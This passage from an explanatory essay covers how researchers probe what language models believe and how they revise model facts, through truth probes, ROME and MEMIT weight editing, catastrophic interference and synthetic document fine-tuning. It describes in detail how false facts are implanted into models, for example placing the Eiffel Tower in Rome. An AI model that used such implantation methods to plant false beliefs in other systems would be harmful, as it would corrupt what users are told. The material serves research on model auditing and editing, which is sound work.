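Marks and Tegmark give some evidence for all four on short factual statements. But the accuracy and use tests can conflict. An internal state that affects what a model asserts may encode the model's mistakes, so a probe that reads it perfectly will be wrong whenever the model is. Restricting the accuracy test to facts the model should have learned helps, but the auditor must then already have some idea of which facts those are. Researchers have also used truth probes to check facts that they implanted by further training, where they at least know what they implanted.

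### Known and unknown names

Some features reflect whether a model recognises what a question is about. Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models for such features, testing them on names of athletes, films, cities and songs. They found some features that were active for names the model could recall facts about and others that were active for names it did not recognise. Strengthening the "unknown" features made a chat model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "known" features made it invent answers about people who did not exist.

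Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By default, features that lead to a refusal are active when someone asks the model a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the refusal features switch off and the model answers "basketball". For the invented name Michael Batkin, they stay on and the model answers that it doesn't know. When the researchers altered these features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

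This is one of the best cases for epistemic status in a network, because the features carry information and the model uses them. But they represent familiarity with a name more than knowledge of a proposition. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising his name apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall a suitable paper.

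### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Each of these probes looks for a property that researchers chose in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation tends to make the model say at some point. For each layer *l*, they calculated

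*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

The matrix *J*ₗ shows how a small change in the vector at layer *l* and position *t* affects, on average, the final vector at the same or a later position *t*′. The average is over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and reading the result as if it were a final vector gives a ranked list of words. Hernandez and colleagues had used a similar average for one relation at a time.

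Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

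The components that the lens picks out also have a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder.

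Information that guides a model's behaviour can differ from what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers swapped the model's internal components for "Spanish" and "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A probe that predicts the model's reports may therefore fail to predict other behaviour that depends on the same fact.

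The lens is less informative about epistemic status. When the researchers told a model to think about citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange", which hardly indicates a belief about oranges. A concept also appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. Nor does the lens show how concepts are related. If it lists "Marco", "tower", "Rome" and "Paris", a reader can't tell whether Marco believes that the tower is in Rome or is travelling from Rome to see it in Paris. Simple facts may not appear at all, since Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that the model can recall them when researchers suppress these components.

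### Facts and other people's beliefs

Cyc can easily separate a person's beliefs from facts by putting each in its own microtheory. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE, a benchmark that tests language models on such distinctions. It uses 500 true and 500 false statements in 13 kinds of question. One kind has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

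The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models. GPT-4o acknowledged users' true beliefs 98.2 per cent of the time, but their false beliefs only 64.4 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. These models had the relevant facts. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that the newest ones were over 90 per cent reliable when they only had to judge statements true or false. On the benchmark's 2024 *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard, models averaged 80.7 per cent on questions about a third person's beliefs and 54.4 per cent on questions about the user's.

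On this task, the models often judged the statement when the question was only about what the user believed. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that the models "failed to correct the false belief", which is almost the reverse of this problem.

More recent work supports this diagnosis. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on the first-person questions, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

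Nguyen and Salim also had another model sort samples of the written reasoning. In about 43 per cent of them, the tested model had mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, it answered correctly in 25.1 per cent of those cases, compared with 75.8 per cent of the rest. Written reasoning is uncertain evidence, so they changed the prompt to test whether this checking caused the errors. For "believe" and similar verbs, an instruction not to check the facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, and an instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2 per cent.

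The models can therefore largely separate "the user believes X" from "X", but they don't reliably do so by default. Even with the helpful instruction, they got about one false belief in five wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the strongest commercial models, so their figures may not apply to those models. These questions also don't show whether a model keeps facts and hearsay apart in its weights, because the prompt states who believes what.

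### Thought logging

Chalmers wants to go beyond testing one distinction at a time and explain an AI system through its attitudes to propositions, such as belief, desire and degrees of confidence. He calls this project propositional interpretability. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because a system that is thinking of an earthquake may be predicting one, trying to cause one, or merely considering what would happen if one occurred.

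The central challenge he sets is thought logging, a program that would record a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a model that is helping a tourist, part of a log might read:

```
Goal:                    I answer the tourist's question.
Judge (credence 0.99):   The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
Suppose:                 The tower moves to Rome.
Judge (credence 0.95):   In that case, visitors to the tower still pay in euros.
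```

Chalmers also describes reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. This would in effect recover the kind of justifications Doyle used, from a system in which nobody had entered them.

No current method comes close to identifying all the propositions a language model represents and whether it believes, wants or merely supposes each one. Probes built for specific propositions can't reveal unexpected ones, and probes for truth don't generally detect goals or suppositions. Sparse autoencoders can find many features without a list of what to look for, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues get closer to whole propositions with probes that find the names and countries in a short text and determine which belong together, producing results such as *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. Chalmers calls this suggestive but far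 from open-ended, and he expects the whole project to take decades.

A complete log of a model's propositional attitudes would arguably be infinite, like an AGM belief set, so Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most significant attitudes.

### Whether there is a single correct log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises a worry from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that more than one set of beliefs and desires can fit all of a person's behavior. Suppose a model always answers "Paris" when asked where the tower is. It may believe that the tower is in Paris and aim to tell the truth, or it may believe that people write that the tower is in Paris and aim to continue text as people would. The logs for these two interpretations would differ in almost every line.

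Chalmers can reply that his project isn't limited to behaviour, because researchers can also examine and alter the network's internal states. They can test cases where truth and common opinion diverge, such as a widespread misconception, and see which one the activations match. This will rule out some interpretations, but perhaps not all. According to the abstract, one must either abandon the idea that the best interpretation determines what a system believes, or find stricter constraints. An auditor can accept a less demanding result, because choosing between two interpretations makes little practical difference if they predict the same answers and the same effects of every intervention. The choice may matter a great deal if they predict different behaviour in a situation nobody has tested.

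Other critics doubt that propositions are the right unit. Consider two networks that both accept "the tower is in Paris or on the moon". One retrieves that sentence directly, while the other retrieves "the tower is in Paris" and infers the longer sentence from it. A log that lists the belief for both omits this difference, which matters for revision. If someone edits both networks to place the tower in Rome, the second will stop accepting the sentence, but the first may not. Reason logging would record the difference, but it would require describing much more of the mechanism.

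Rosa makes a different objection, that some uncertainty is about a question and not about any proposition. Maria, a young pupil, knows that there are eight planets but hasn't learned their names. She can wonder which planet is the largest without any degree of confidence that it is Jupiter, because she has no concept of Jupiter. A log restricted to propositions would not record her uncertainty. A symbolic program could store the question itself as an entry. Chalmers is willing to widen his categories, for example to cover map-like representations that don't resemble sentences, and nothing obvious prevents him from adding questions.

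### Whether norms of coherence apply to models

Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, like the AGM postulates, assumes that beliefs should fit together. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether this requirement applies to language models. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is arational because it has no beliefs that could fit together or conflict.

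Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text may represent the world without being beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false. Someone who believes she is the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, while someone who only imagines it makes no mistake. The model's standard of success is prediction, so a false representation of the world would not be defective if it helped the model predict its training text better.

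Further training can make truth part of what a language model's internal states are for, as when people rate a chat model's answers and reward truthful ones. The norms of coherence can then apply to those states. Raters reward what *seems* true to them, along with helpfulness and brevity, so they sometimes reward false answers. That alone doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, since schoolteachers also sometimes reward wrong answers and we still think their pupils have beliefs. Rater error is a stronger objection on subjects where raters are often wrong, because there the training would favour convincing falsehoods over truth.

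An engineer can object when Doyle's truth maintenance system labels both a statement and its negation IN, whether or not the system has beliefs. For a language model, the question of belief matters more because it affects how to interpret a contradiction. If the norms of belief apply, contradictory answers reveal a fault in what the model believes. If they don't, the answers may be accurate predictions of two kinds of text, and there may be no real opinion for an auditor to find.

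### What an auditor can read today

An auditor can tell fairly well whether a name is familiar to a current model, and can often detect that an answer is a guess. Truth probes separate short true and false statements with high accuracy on material similar to the data the probes were trained on, but their accuracy on new material is hard to predict. When a prompt attributes a belief to someone, a model can usually keep that belief separate from the facts if the question makes the task clear.

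Even a good probe raises many false alarms when the statements it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 of a model's statements, 100 of which the model itself represents as false. A probe that is right 95 per cent of the time for both groups will flag 95 of those 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900. Only about one in six flagged statements is one the model represents as false. The probe can still narrow the search from 10,000 statements to 590, which people could check by other means.

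The remaining distinctions are much harder to read. None of these methods can reliably distinguish a default assumption from an established fact when the model is equally confident of both. They also cannot show whether a fact in the weights came from a guidebook or an atlas unless developers label sources during training. Withdrawal is even harder to detect because it depends on a proposition's history. If a model assigns a low probability to the claim that the tower is in Tokyo, its activations may look the same whether it once held the claim and withdrew it or never held it.

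## Revising one fact by editing the weights

In a symbolic system, someone can change the Eiffel Tower's recorded location to Rome by editing one line and then dealing with whatever depended on it. A language model doesn't store the location in a single editable line, and retraining it from scratch is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed model editing, in which they change some of the weights to alter one fact and try to leave everything else unchanged. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published alongside causal tracing, their technique for finding which activations help a model recall a fact.

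### How ROME rewrites a fact

A feed-forward layer contains two tables of weights. The first determines how strongly each neuron responds to the input, and the second, *W*, turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. ROME treats *W* as an associative memory. Its key is the full list of neuron activations for a subject, and its value is the resulting output. (In the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues, each neuron had a key and a value of its own.) An edit takes four steps:

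1. **Choose a layer.** In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over best to new wordings at around the 18th of the 48 layers.
2. **Compute the key *k*\*.** The program runs short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" after random opening words, and averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
3. **Find the value *v*\*.** With the weights fixed, the program searches for an output vector that makes "Rome" as probable as possible after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". It also penalises changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
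4. **Change the weights.** The new table is

*W*′ = *W* + *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *L* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*L* is the difference between the desired output and the current one, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, divided by a single number. The table *C* = *KK*ᵀ, whose inverse is *C*⁻¹, shows how the layer's usual keys overlap. Each column of *K* is one key, and Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to *W* is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row.

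This table has the smallest total squared error on the old facts of any table that gives exactly *v*\* for *k*\*. The derivation assumes that *W* already minimises the error on the old values, *V*, so *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. Adding the condition *W*′*k*\* = *v*\* with a Lagrange multiplier *L* gives *W*′*C* = *VK*ᵀ + *Lk*\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = *Lk*\*ᵀ, and multiplying by *C*⁻¹ gives the formula.

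For a two-dimensional case, take the overlapping keys from the associative memory again, (0.6, 0.8) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Tokyo Tower. Paris is still (1, 1) and Tokyo (1, −1), and Rome is (−1, 1). A table *W* that gets both towers right, and the matching *C*, are:

```
W                   C                   C⁻¹
  1.0    0.5          1.36   0.48         1.00   −0.75
 −1.0    2.0          0.48   0.64        −0.75    2.125
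```

Multiplying *C*⁻¹ by the Eiffel Tower's key gives (0, 1.25), and the divisor in *L* is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The current output is (1, 1), so *L* = (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−2, 0). The edit is then:

```
change              W′
  0.0   −2.5          1.0   −2.0
  0.0    0.0         −1.0    2.0
```

The Eiffel Tower's output is now (0.6 − 1.6, −0.6 + 1.6) = (−1, 1), the vector for Rome. The Tokyo Tower's output is still (1, −1). Without *C*⁻¹, which accounts for the overlap, it would have moved to (−0.2, −1).

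The edit changes the output for any other key *k* by *L* times the number (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. This number is zero for the Tokyo Tower, but it can't be zero for every other subject in a real layer, because a model stores facts about far more subjects than a key has entries. Using *C* keeps these changes small only on average.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. After editing, GPT-2 XL almost always preferred the new answer to the old one, and did so for 96.4 per cent of reworded questions. For similar subjects, it preferred the correct answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer inserted the false statements just as well, but the model then preferred the correct answer for similar subjects only 40.4 per cent of the time.

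### Editing many facts together

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the exact new value, whereas MEMIT minimizes the combined squared error on new and old facts. In the two-tower example, weighting the new and old facts equally would move the Eiffel Tower's output only halfway, to (0, 1). A designer can give the new facts more weight, but this increases the risk to the old ones.

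*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts each change to the null space of the keys to be protected, meaning the directions in which those keys have almost no component. The Tokyo Tower's key is (1, 0), so a change confined to the second column of *W* can't alter the output for that key. The edit above happens to have this form already, but ROME's formula doesn't guarantee it when there are many facts.

### Edits away from where the fact is stored

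ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. Averaging over many facts, Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at roughly the layers where tracing showed large effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this match also holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. For each edit, they calculated the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the maximum possible increase.

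Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, although they should have been if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation was slightly negative at that layer, at −0.13, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. There was little variation left for tracing to explain, because edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase at every tested layer except the last. However, Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other measures of success, editing methods and models.

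They also tried an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the editor has to restore the true answer when the subject's name is noisy. Tracing did predict success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

One likely reason is that all layers add their outputs to the same vector. A strong signal for "Rome" from one layer can outweigh a signal for "Paris" from another. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the old fact was in the edited weights, or that the edit erased it. An edit meant to delete private information, for instance, may change the model's answer but leave the information in the weights.

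### Following the Eiffel Tower to Rome

A model that answers "Rome" should also change its answers to some other questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses six kinds of test, five of which apply to the tower:

| Test | Question | Answer after a full revision |
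|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new city | Which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber |
| Reaching the edit from another subject | Where is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome |
| Other names | Where is *la Tour Eiffel*? | Rome |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron |

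The sixth kind covers relations with several answers. For example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother should not remove his sister from the model's answers about his siblings. The currency question would be a poor test of an edit to the tower's location, because a model that still placed it in France would also output "the euro".

The reversal curse also affects edits. Meng and colleagues note that using ROME to change the Space Needle's location in a model does not change the model's answer about Seattle's landmark. Similarly, a model could still name the Eiffel Tower as the famous tower in Paris after the edit to its location.

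RippleEdits contains 4,000 edits, half of them recent real facts and half false ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules for 54 relations to work out what else each edit should change. They scored only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent across models and methods.

Edits usually carried over to a subject's other names. In GPT-2 XL, ROME did much worse on the remaining tests, scoring 26.5 per cent on logical generalisation and about 38 per cent on each kind of combined question. Editing was especially difficult for popular subjects, which have more related facts. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

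ROME also impaired the model's recall of unrelated facts about the edited subject. The model had answered correctly on all of these facts before the edit, but it got only 37.6 per cent right afterwards. On CounterFact, ROME did little harm to *other* subjects. The two benchmarks score answers differently, but the formula also suggests why the results diverge. The table *C* protects other subjects' keys, but every fact about the tower shares the tower's own key, so changing the output for that key can disturb the model's answers about the tower's height or material.

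An out-of-date symbolic system tends to keep old conclusions, whereas an edited network often gives no real answer or a new wrong one. Of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits, only 20.5 per cent were the old answer, 45 per cent were not real answers, and 34.5 per cent were wrong in some other way. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with the first vaccine, which extends the edit to related text but has no factual support.

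### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. In one example, two edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and place the University of Glasgow's headquarters in Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. To answer "Beijing", the model has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that the university employed Watt.

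GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of such questions correctly before editing, but only 7.4 per cent after ROME and 7.0 per cent after MEMIT. After ROME, it could still recall every separate fact in the chain in 84.6 per cent of cases. When the model wrote out its intermediate steps, its score after ROME rose to 19.9 per cent, about half its score before editing.

How ROME's key is computed may explain part of this. The key comes from activations at the subject's name, but the question about WALL-E doesn't mention the University of Glasgow. If the model works out the university only in a later layer, the edited layer has already run. Writing out the steps puts the name in the text, where the edited layer can respond to it.

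A second set of questions used real changes, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as British prime minister. ROME inserted every new fact, yet the model then answered only 0.3 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly, or 11.3 per cent when it wrote out its steps. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code an answer without integrating the new fact with the old ones.

*ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalisation as the hardest kind of ripple effect. To address this, it uses logical rules to guide chains of edits, which can help if the rules cover the case. But someone then has to supply the links between facts, much as the builders of a symbolic system do.

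### Less forgiving tests and longer sequences

Even the success rates for single facts can be too high. Many tests use teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines as giving the model the question together with the correct answer, and checking its prediction for each token of that answer. If the correct answer is "Rome, Italy" and the model predicts "Paris" first, the test marks that token wrong but supplies "Rome", so the model may still get credit for "Italy", whereas in real use it would continue from "Paris".

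*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with ordinary generation. Every editing method did worse when the model had to generate its own answer, and the weaker methods lost the most. Reported success rates therefore understate the difference between weak and strong methods.

Users also need to make more than one correction over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another. As the edits accumulated, the model forgot earlier ones and gave more wrong answers about similar subjects. It forgot almost three times as many facts with ROME as with MEMIT. In medical tests, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that LoRA, a further-training method that learns small additions to the weight tables, had near-zero accuracy after 50 to 100 updates, while AlphaEdit kept moderate accuracy after 100.

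*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that after 2,000 successive edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the model loses its general language ability as well as the new facts. But editing still works when the program computes 10,000 changes together as one batch. The network therefore has room for the new facts, and the failure comes from adding them one at a time. An operator could keep a list of every correction and reapply the whole list to the original model, but the list would then be an explicit record outside the weights.

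Recent papers offer two explanations for the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a model's general abilities to the directions in which its weight tables have the strongest effect. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. Protecting them improved results in sequences of up to 20,000 edits, so 2,000 is not a fixed limit.

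*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on directions in which activations normally vary little. Even a small edit can be large compared with that variation, and further edits shift the directions themselves. The two accounts are compatible because one concerns the weights and the other the activations.

Some methods weaken much sooner under demanding tests. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models follow instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score for the paper's own method fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

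### What counts as a correct revision

If a revision places a tower in Rome, testers can mark "Italy" as the right answer for its country, but many revisions have no agreed answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) sets out twelve open problems. Eight concern what makes a revision good or how to test it, and most of these apply to people and symbolic systems as much as to networks.

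Some new facts leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. AGM leaves this choice to an ordering of beliefs. Background beliefs also matter. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so even a green apple slightly supports the claim about ravens. The amount of support depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are. Two reasonable believers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and a tester can't fault an edited model without knowing its other beliefs.

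Developers might want a model to accept any correction they make, as AGM's Success postulate requires. But if the correction were that the moon is made of cheese, nobody could list all its consequences. A reviser must also decide when to stop working out consequences, because trying to make its beliefs perfectly coherent could use up all its time.

An edit request usually consists of a prompt and a new answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", without a source or reason. ROME therefore can't distinguish correcting a mistake from recording a change in the world, or weigh a request to change the Eiffel Tower's location against the evidence that it is in Paris.

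The problems with tests are more practical. It is hard to say how probable it is that a newly discovered vertebrate is venomous, and experts may disagree. Some benchmarks include claims too vague to be simply true or false, such as that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. Most also test edits that replace true answers with false ones, although users mainly want to correct errors, and earlier work found that correcting errors is harder.

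The other four problems are specific to language models:

- A model may imitate many authors without having beliefs of its own, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes.
- It may be more like a database, which has no aim of keeping its contents consistent.
- Training on fixed text gives it little reason to learn how to revise beliefs, so a few more training steps may not trigger anything like revision.
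- It can express 80 per cent confidence through its token probabilities or in words, and changing one may leave the other as it was.

These four problems come mainly from how developers train language models. A network with distributed storage that was trained differently might not have them.

### A comparison with exact Bayesian answers

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built a simplified world in which they could calculate what a rational believer should conclude. They took names and relations from the database Wikidata and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied, for example, affected their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, from scratch on them. The model learned more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 basic facts.

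A Bayesian model counted the same sentences. If a person appears with school *o* in *n*ₒ sentences, the probability of that school is

*P*(*o*) = (1 + *n*ₒ) / Σ(1 + *n*)

where the sum covers all possible schools. The Bayesian model treats an edit as extra observations, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make the new answer at least 95 per cent probable. It then calculates the person's occupation from the possible schools:

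*P*(occupation) = Σ *P*(occupation | school) × *P*(school)

Suppose 70 per cent of people from the new school are politicians, compared with 10 per cent from the old one. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the person is from the new school and a 5 per cent chance that they are from the old one, the probability that they are a politician is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a rank-one form of LoRA, which earlier studies had found competitive with ROME. The model gave the new answer to the edited question every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed a dependent answer, such as the person's occupation, the model's answer matched the Bayesian one only 1 per cent of the time. In one case, changing a woman's university should have made politician her most likely occupation, but the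 model did not make that inference. It also did not learn to label the newly inserted sentences as true.

The model was small and violated basic rules of logic even before the edits, so a larger one might do better. The Bayesian standard is also demanding because it predicts people's occupations only from their schools. This is correct in the invented world, where each occupation sentence is a random draw that depends on the school. In the real world, someone who had often read that a woman was a film producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she had attended a different university.

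The 1 per cent result need not come from distributed storage, because a symbolic system would fail in the same way if it stored each occupation as a separate line with no justification linking it to the school. Doyle's justifications would prevent this, but none of the editing methods described here finds or creates anything like them in the weights. Shared weights also cause a different kind of failure. Correcting the tower's city can damage the model's stored information about the tower's height, and thousands of separate corrections can damage its general language ability.

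## Revising a network by further training

Model editing changes a fact by calculating new values for a few tables of weights. Developers more often train the network further on examples of what should change. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that further training can make a network lose most of what it had learned, a problem they called catastrophic interference.

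### Learning the twos and losing the ones

McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add, in roughly the order a child might learn. They first trained it by back-propagation on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had mastered these, they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums, such as 2 + 5 and 8 + 2. Only 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belong to both sets, so the second round of training left out the other 15 ones sums. The network learned the twos, but within the first few passes it was getting most of the ones wrong.

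People forget too, but usually more slowly. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) compares the network with people who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs fairly gradually, even though the second list competed directly with the first. The twos facts, such as 2 + 5 = 7, are consistent with the ones facts, such as 1 + 5 = 6, so under AGM's Vacuity postulate the network should have learned the twos without losing any of the ones.

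### Why new examples overwrite old ones

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. For the associative memory, one step on a fact with key *k* and value *v* is

*W*′ = *W* + *η* *ek*ᵀ, where *e* = *v* − *Wk*

Here *e* is the error and *η* sets the size of the step. The same step changes the output for any other key *k*′ by *η* *e*(*k*·*k*′). This change doesn't depend on the correct answer for *k*′, so if the two keys overlap, the output for *k*′ changes whether or not it was already right.

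Take the overlapping keys from before, (0.6, 0.8) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Tokyo Tower, with (1, 1) for Paris and (1, −1) for Tokyo. Start with all weights at zero and let *η* = 1, which corrects the current error completely because the keys have length 1. Training on the two towers in turn gives:

```
trained on          Eiffel Tower's output    Tokyo Tower's output
1. Eiffel Tower       (1.00,  1.00)            (0.60,  0.60)
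2. Tokyo Tower        (1.24,  0.04)            (1.00, −1.00)
3. Eiffel Tower       (1.00,  1.00)            (0.86, −0.42)
4. Tokyo Tower        (1.09,  0.65)            (1.00, −1.00)
```

After step 2, the network's output for the Eiffel Tower is almost exactly halfway between Paris and Tokyo. Training on the Tokyo Skytree next would change the answer to Tokyo. Alternating between the two towers avoids this. Each step still disturbs the answer for the other tower, but only 0.6 times as much as the step before, so after ten or so steps both answers are nearly exact.

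Interference therefore depends on how much the patterns overlap and on whether training still includes the old examples. A designer can reduce the overlap, but the network needs some overlap to generalise.

### A fast store and a slow one

The brain also stores memories in connections between cells, yet people can learn a new fact in one go without losing their old memories. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) start from the finding that damage to the hippocampus and nearby structures disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. Their paper, *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposes that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later reinstates them, while the neocortex learns slowly. On this account, the reinstated memories reach the neocortex interleaved with others, so it can integrate them without disrupting the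 structure it has already learned.

To demonstrate the benefit of interleaving, they used a network already trained on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. They then added the penguin, a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but made more errors about what other living things can do. When they mixed the penguin with the old examples, it learned more slowly but lost little of its old knowledge. In the theory, the hippocampus remembers the penguin during this slower learning.

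The penguin is a hard case because it breaks the pattern set by the other birds. McClelland reported in 2013 that a similar network learned new animals much faster, and with little interference, if they fitted the categories it already had. In the simulations, all the old facts were also available to mix with new ones. A language model's developers can't repeat all of its training text for every correction, but they can mix in a sample.

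### Documents that presuppose a new fact

The model-editing methods specify a new fact as a prompt and an answer. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains a model further on thousands of machine-generated documents written as if the fact were already known. To teach a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a developer could generate reviews of Roman hotels with a view of the tower, or an engineering report on its foundations beside the Tiber.

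Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model. For each fact, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true. From this description, another language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for individual documents. It then wrote the full texts and revised them once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and typically cost about 80 dollars per fact. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model on the mixture with LoRA. The web pages were mainly meant to stop the model from bringing up the new fact everywhere, but mixing them in also resembles McClelland's interleaving.

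The description specifies some details that an edit request leaves out. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same. Whoever writes the description can decide which, and the same outcome can then appear in the documents.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. The model should use the fact in related tasks and maintain it when a critic challenges it, and its activations should resemble those for genuine knowledge. These tests overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for calling an internal state a belief, but those standards don't include the critic's challenge.

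The researchers compared synthetic documents with two other methods. One was a prompt asserting the false fact, the most effective of 20 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. The other was the editing method AlphaEdit. They tested 24 false facts of four kinds:

| Kind of false fact | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | Nothing in the training data |
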